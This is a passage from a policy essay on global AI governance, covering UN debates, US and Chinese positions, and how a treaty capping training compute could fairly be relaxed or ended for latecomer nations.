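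A bloc's statement doesn't prove that each member country agrees with it, let alone that country's people. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in the statement Uruguay delivered for the Group of 77, but Uruguay's own statement called for AI grounded in human rights law.

The demands grew sharper in September, when the Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told a Security Council session on AI that developing countries should not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" or receive standards they had little part in writing. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reports that 128 delegations raised AI at the UN this year, compared with five delegations four years ago.

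The United States accepts very little of this. Its technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in February that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). It sent working-level officials to Geneva, and it prefers arrangements that it leads, such as Pax Silica, a non-binding initiative on AI and chip supply chains with 24 signatories. Brookings reports that many signatories want reassurance that they will keep their access to American models. The US and China did agree in September to keep talking about AI and to discuss notifying each other of incidents (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026), but latecomers have no part in those talks.

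China supports a central role for the UN and has its own World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in July. Participants in a Brookings discussion saw few clear commitments in it and noted that few African countries had joined. China also gives up little by supporting UN talks while they produce no binding limits.

On 25 November a General Assembly committee approved a Russian-sponsored draft affirming the UN's role in discussing non-military AI, after objections from the US and the European Union. The vote was 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions, so fewer than half of the countries taking part voted for even this modest text (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026).

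Agreement among states would also leave out the companies. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, points out that private firms decide what frontier AI to build, how fast and with what safeguards. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members committed to making their technology laws comply with human rights, but only called on companies to respect those rights. Even if latecomers won every vote, they would have no control over a company unless its government or a contract bound it.

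### When a limit should end

A cap that is fair for five years can become unfair if it lasts thirty, because a temporary sacrifice becomes a permanently lower position for latecomer nations. Finke studied when an agreement limiting training compute should be relaxed or ended, and found that none of the earlier treaties he surveyed, including the NPT, specified conditions that would show its purpose had been achieved.

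Finke rates possible conditions by how accurately they track the danger, how easily members can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and how well they have worked before. He doesn't rate them on fairness between strong and weak members, so the last column here adds it.

| Way to end or relax a limit | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | Main problem for latecomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Poorly | Yes | Leaders prepare to race on the day it ends |
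| Progress in safety, perhaps as experts judge it | Well | Partly | Leaders may choose the experts |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Poorly | No | Only countries with chips gain much by leaving |

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A member could withdraw on four months' notice, about the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built. The notice is meant to let members stay ahead if a country outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips to compete.

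Four months' notice of withdrawal might be enough for the United States, which already has the chips and engineers. Malaysia could give the same notice and find that nobody would sell it chips afterwards. An equal right to leave therefore gives leading countries much more bargaining power than it gives latecomers.

Expert judgement is the best guide to whether the danger has passed, but the experts must be credible to everyone. Finke suggests starting with a survey of specialists in the US and China. The survey should also include specialists from latecomer countries, who may weigh the drawbacks of waiting differently. Members would still need to make the final decision, because how much risk to accept is a political judgement.

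If leading nations control renewal, a temporary limit can turn into a permanent ranking. Suppose each leader has a veto. A leader that likes its position can keep the limit forever if members must vote to lift it, and a leader that expects to win a race can end the limit if members must vote to renew it. Finke mentions that a treaty could let a selected group of members approve the next phase, and the same problem would arise if that group consisted of leaders. He also warns that if a limit could end only once a certain state had joined a global AI project, that state could keep the limit in force by staying out.

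Separate votes on the limit on dangerous training and on the leaders' exemptions would stop leaders from using the danger as an excuse to keep those exemptions. The limit could continue for short periods on the advice of independent experts, while latecomers voted on the exemptions.

The size of each relaxation matters too. Under the assumptions used earlier for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, a country that wanted to use a higher limit would have to buy:

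10²⁵ FLOP: about 2,900 chips, or $87 million

10²⁶ FLOP: about 29,000 chips, or $870 million

Many middle-income countries could afford the smaller step. A sudden jump to 10²⁶ would mostly benefit the countries that already had the chips, which could be well ahead before anyone else finished building. Finke also envisages gradual increases. Announcing each increase a year ahead and letting latecomers order chips during that year would give them a real chance to use it.

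### Signs that consent is nominal

A latecomer's agreement deserves little weight if several of these are true:

- It saw the text only after the leaders had settled it, or had too few experts to assess it. The Group of 77 had to ask for travel support so that its members could attend the Geneva Dialogue, according to G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) from April.
- Refusing would have cost it chips or models that it could buy before the talks began.
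- Its duties are binding and start at once, while the leaders' duties are voluntary or start later.
- Inspectors visit its data centres but not the leaders' laboratories.
- The leaders can change the terms without its vote, or block a finding that they have broken them.
- It may withdraw, but would have no supplier if it did.
- The limit has an end date that only the leaders can move.
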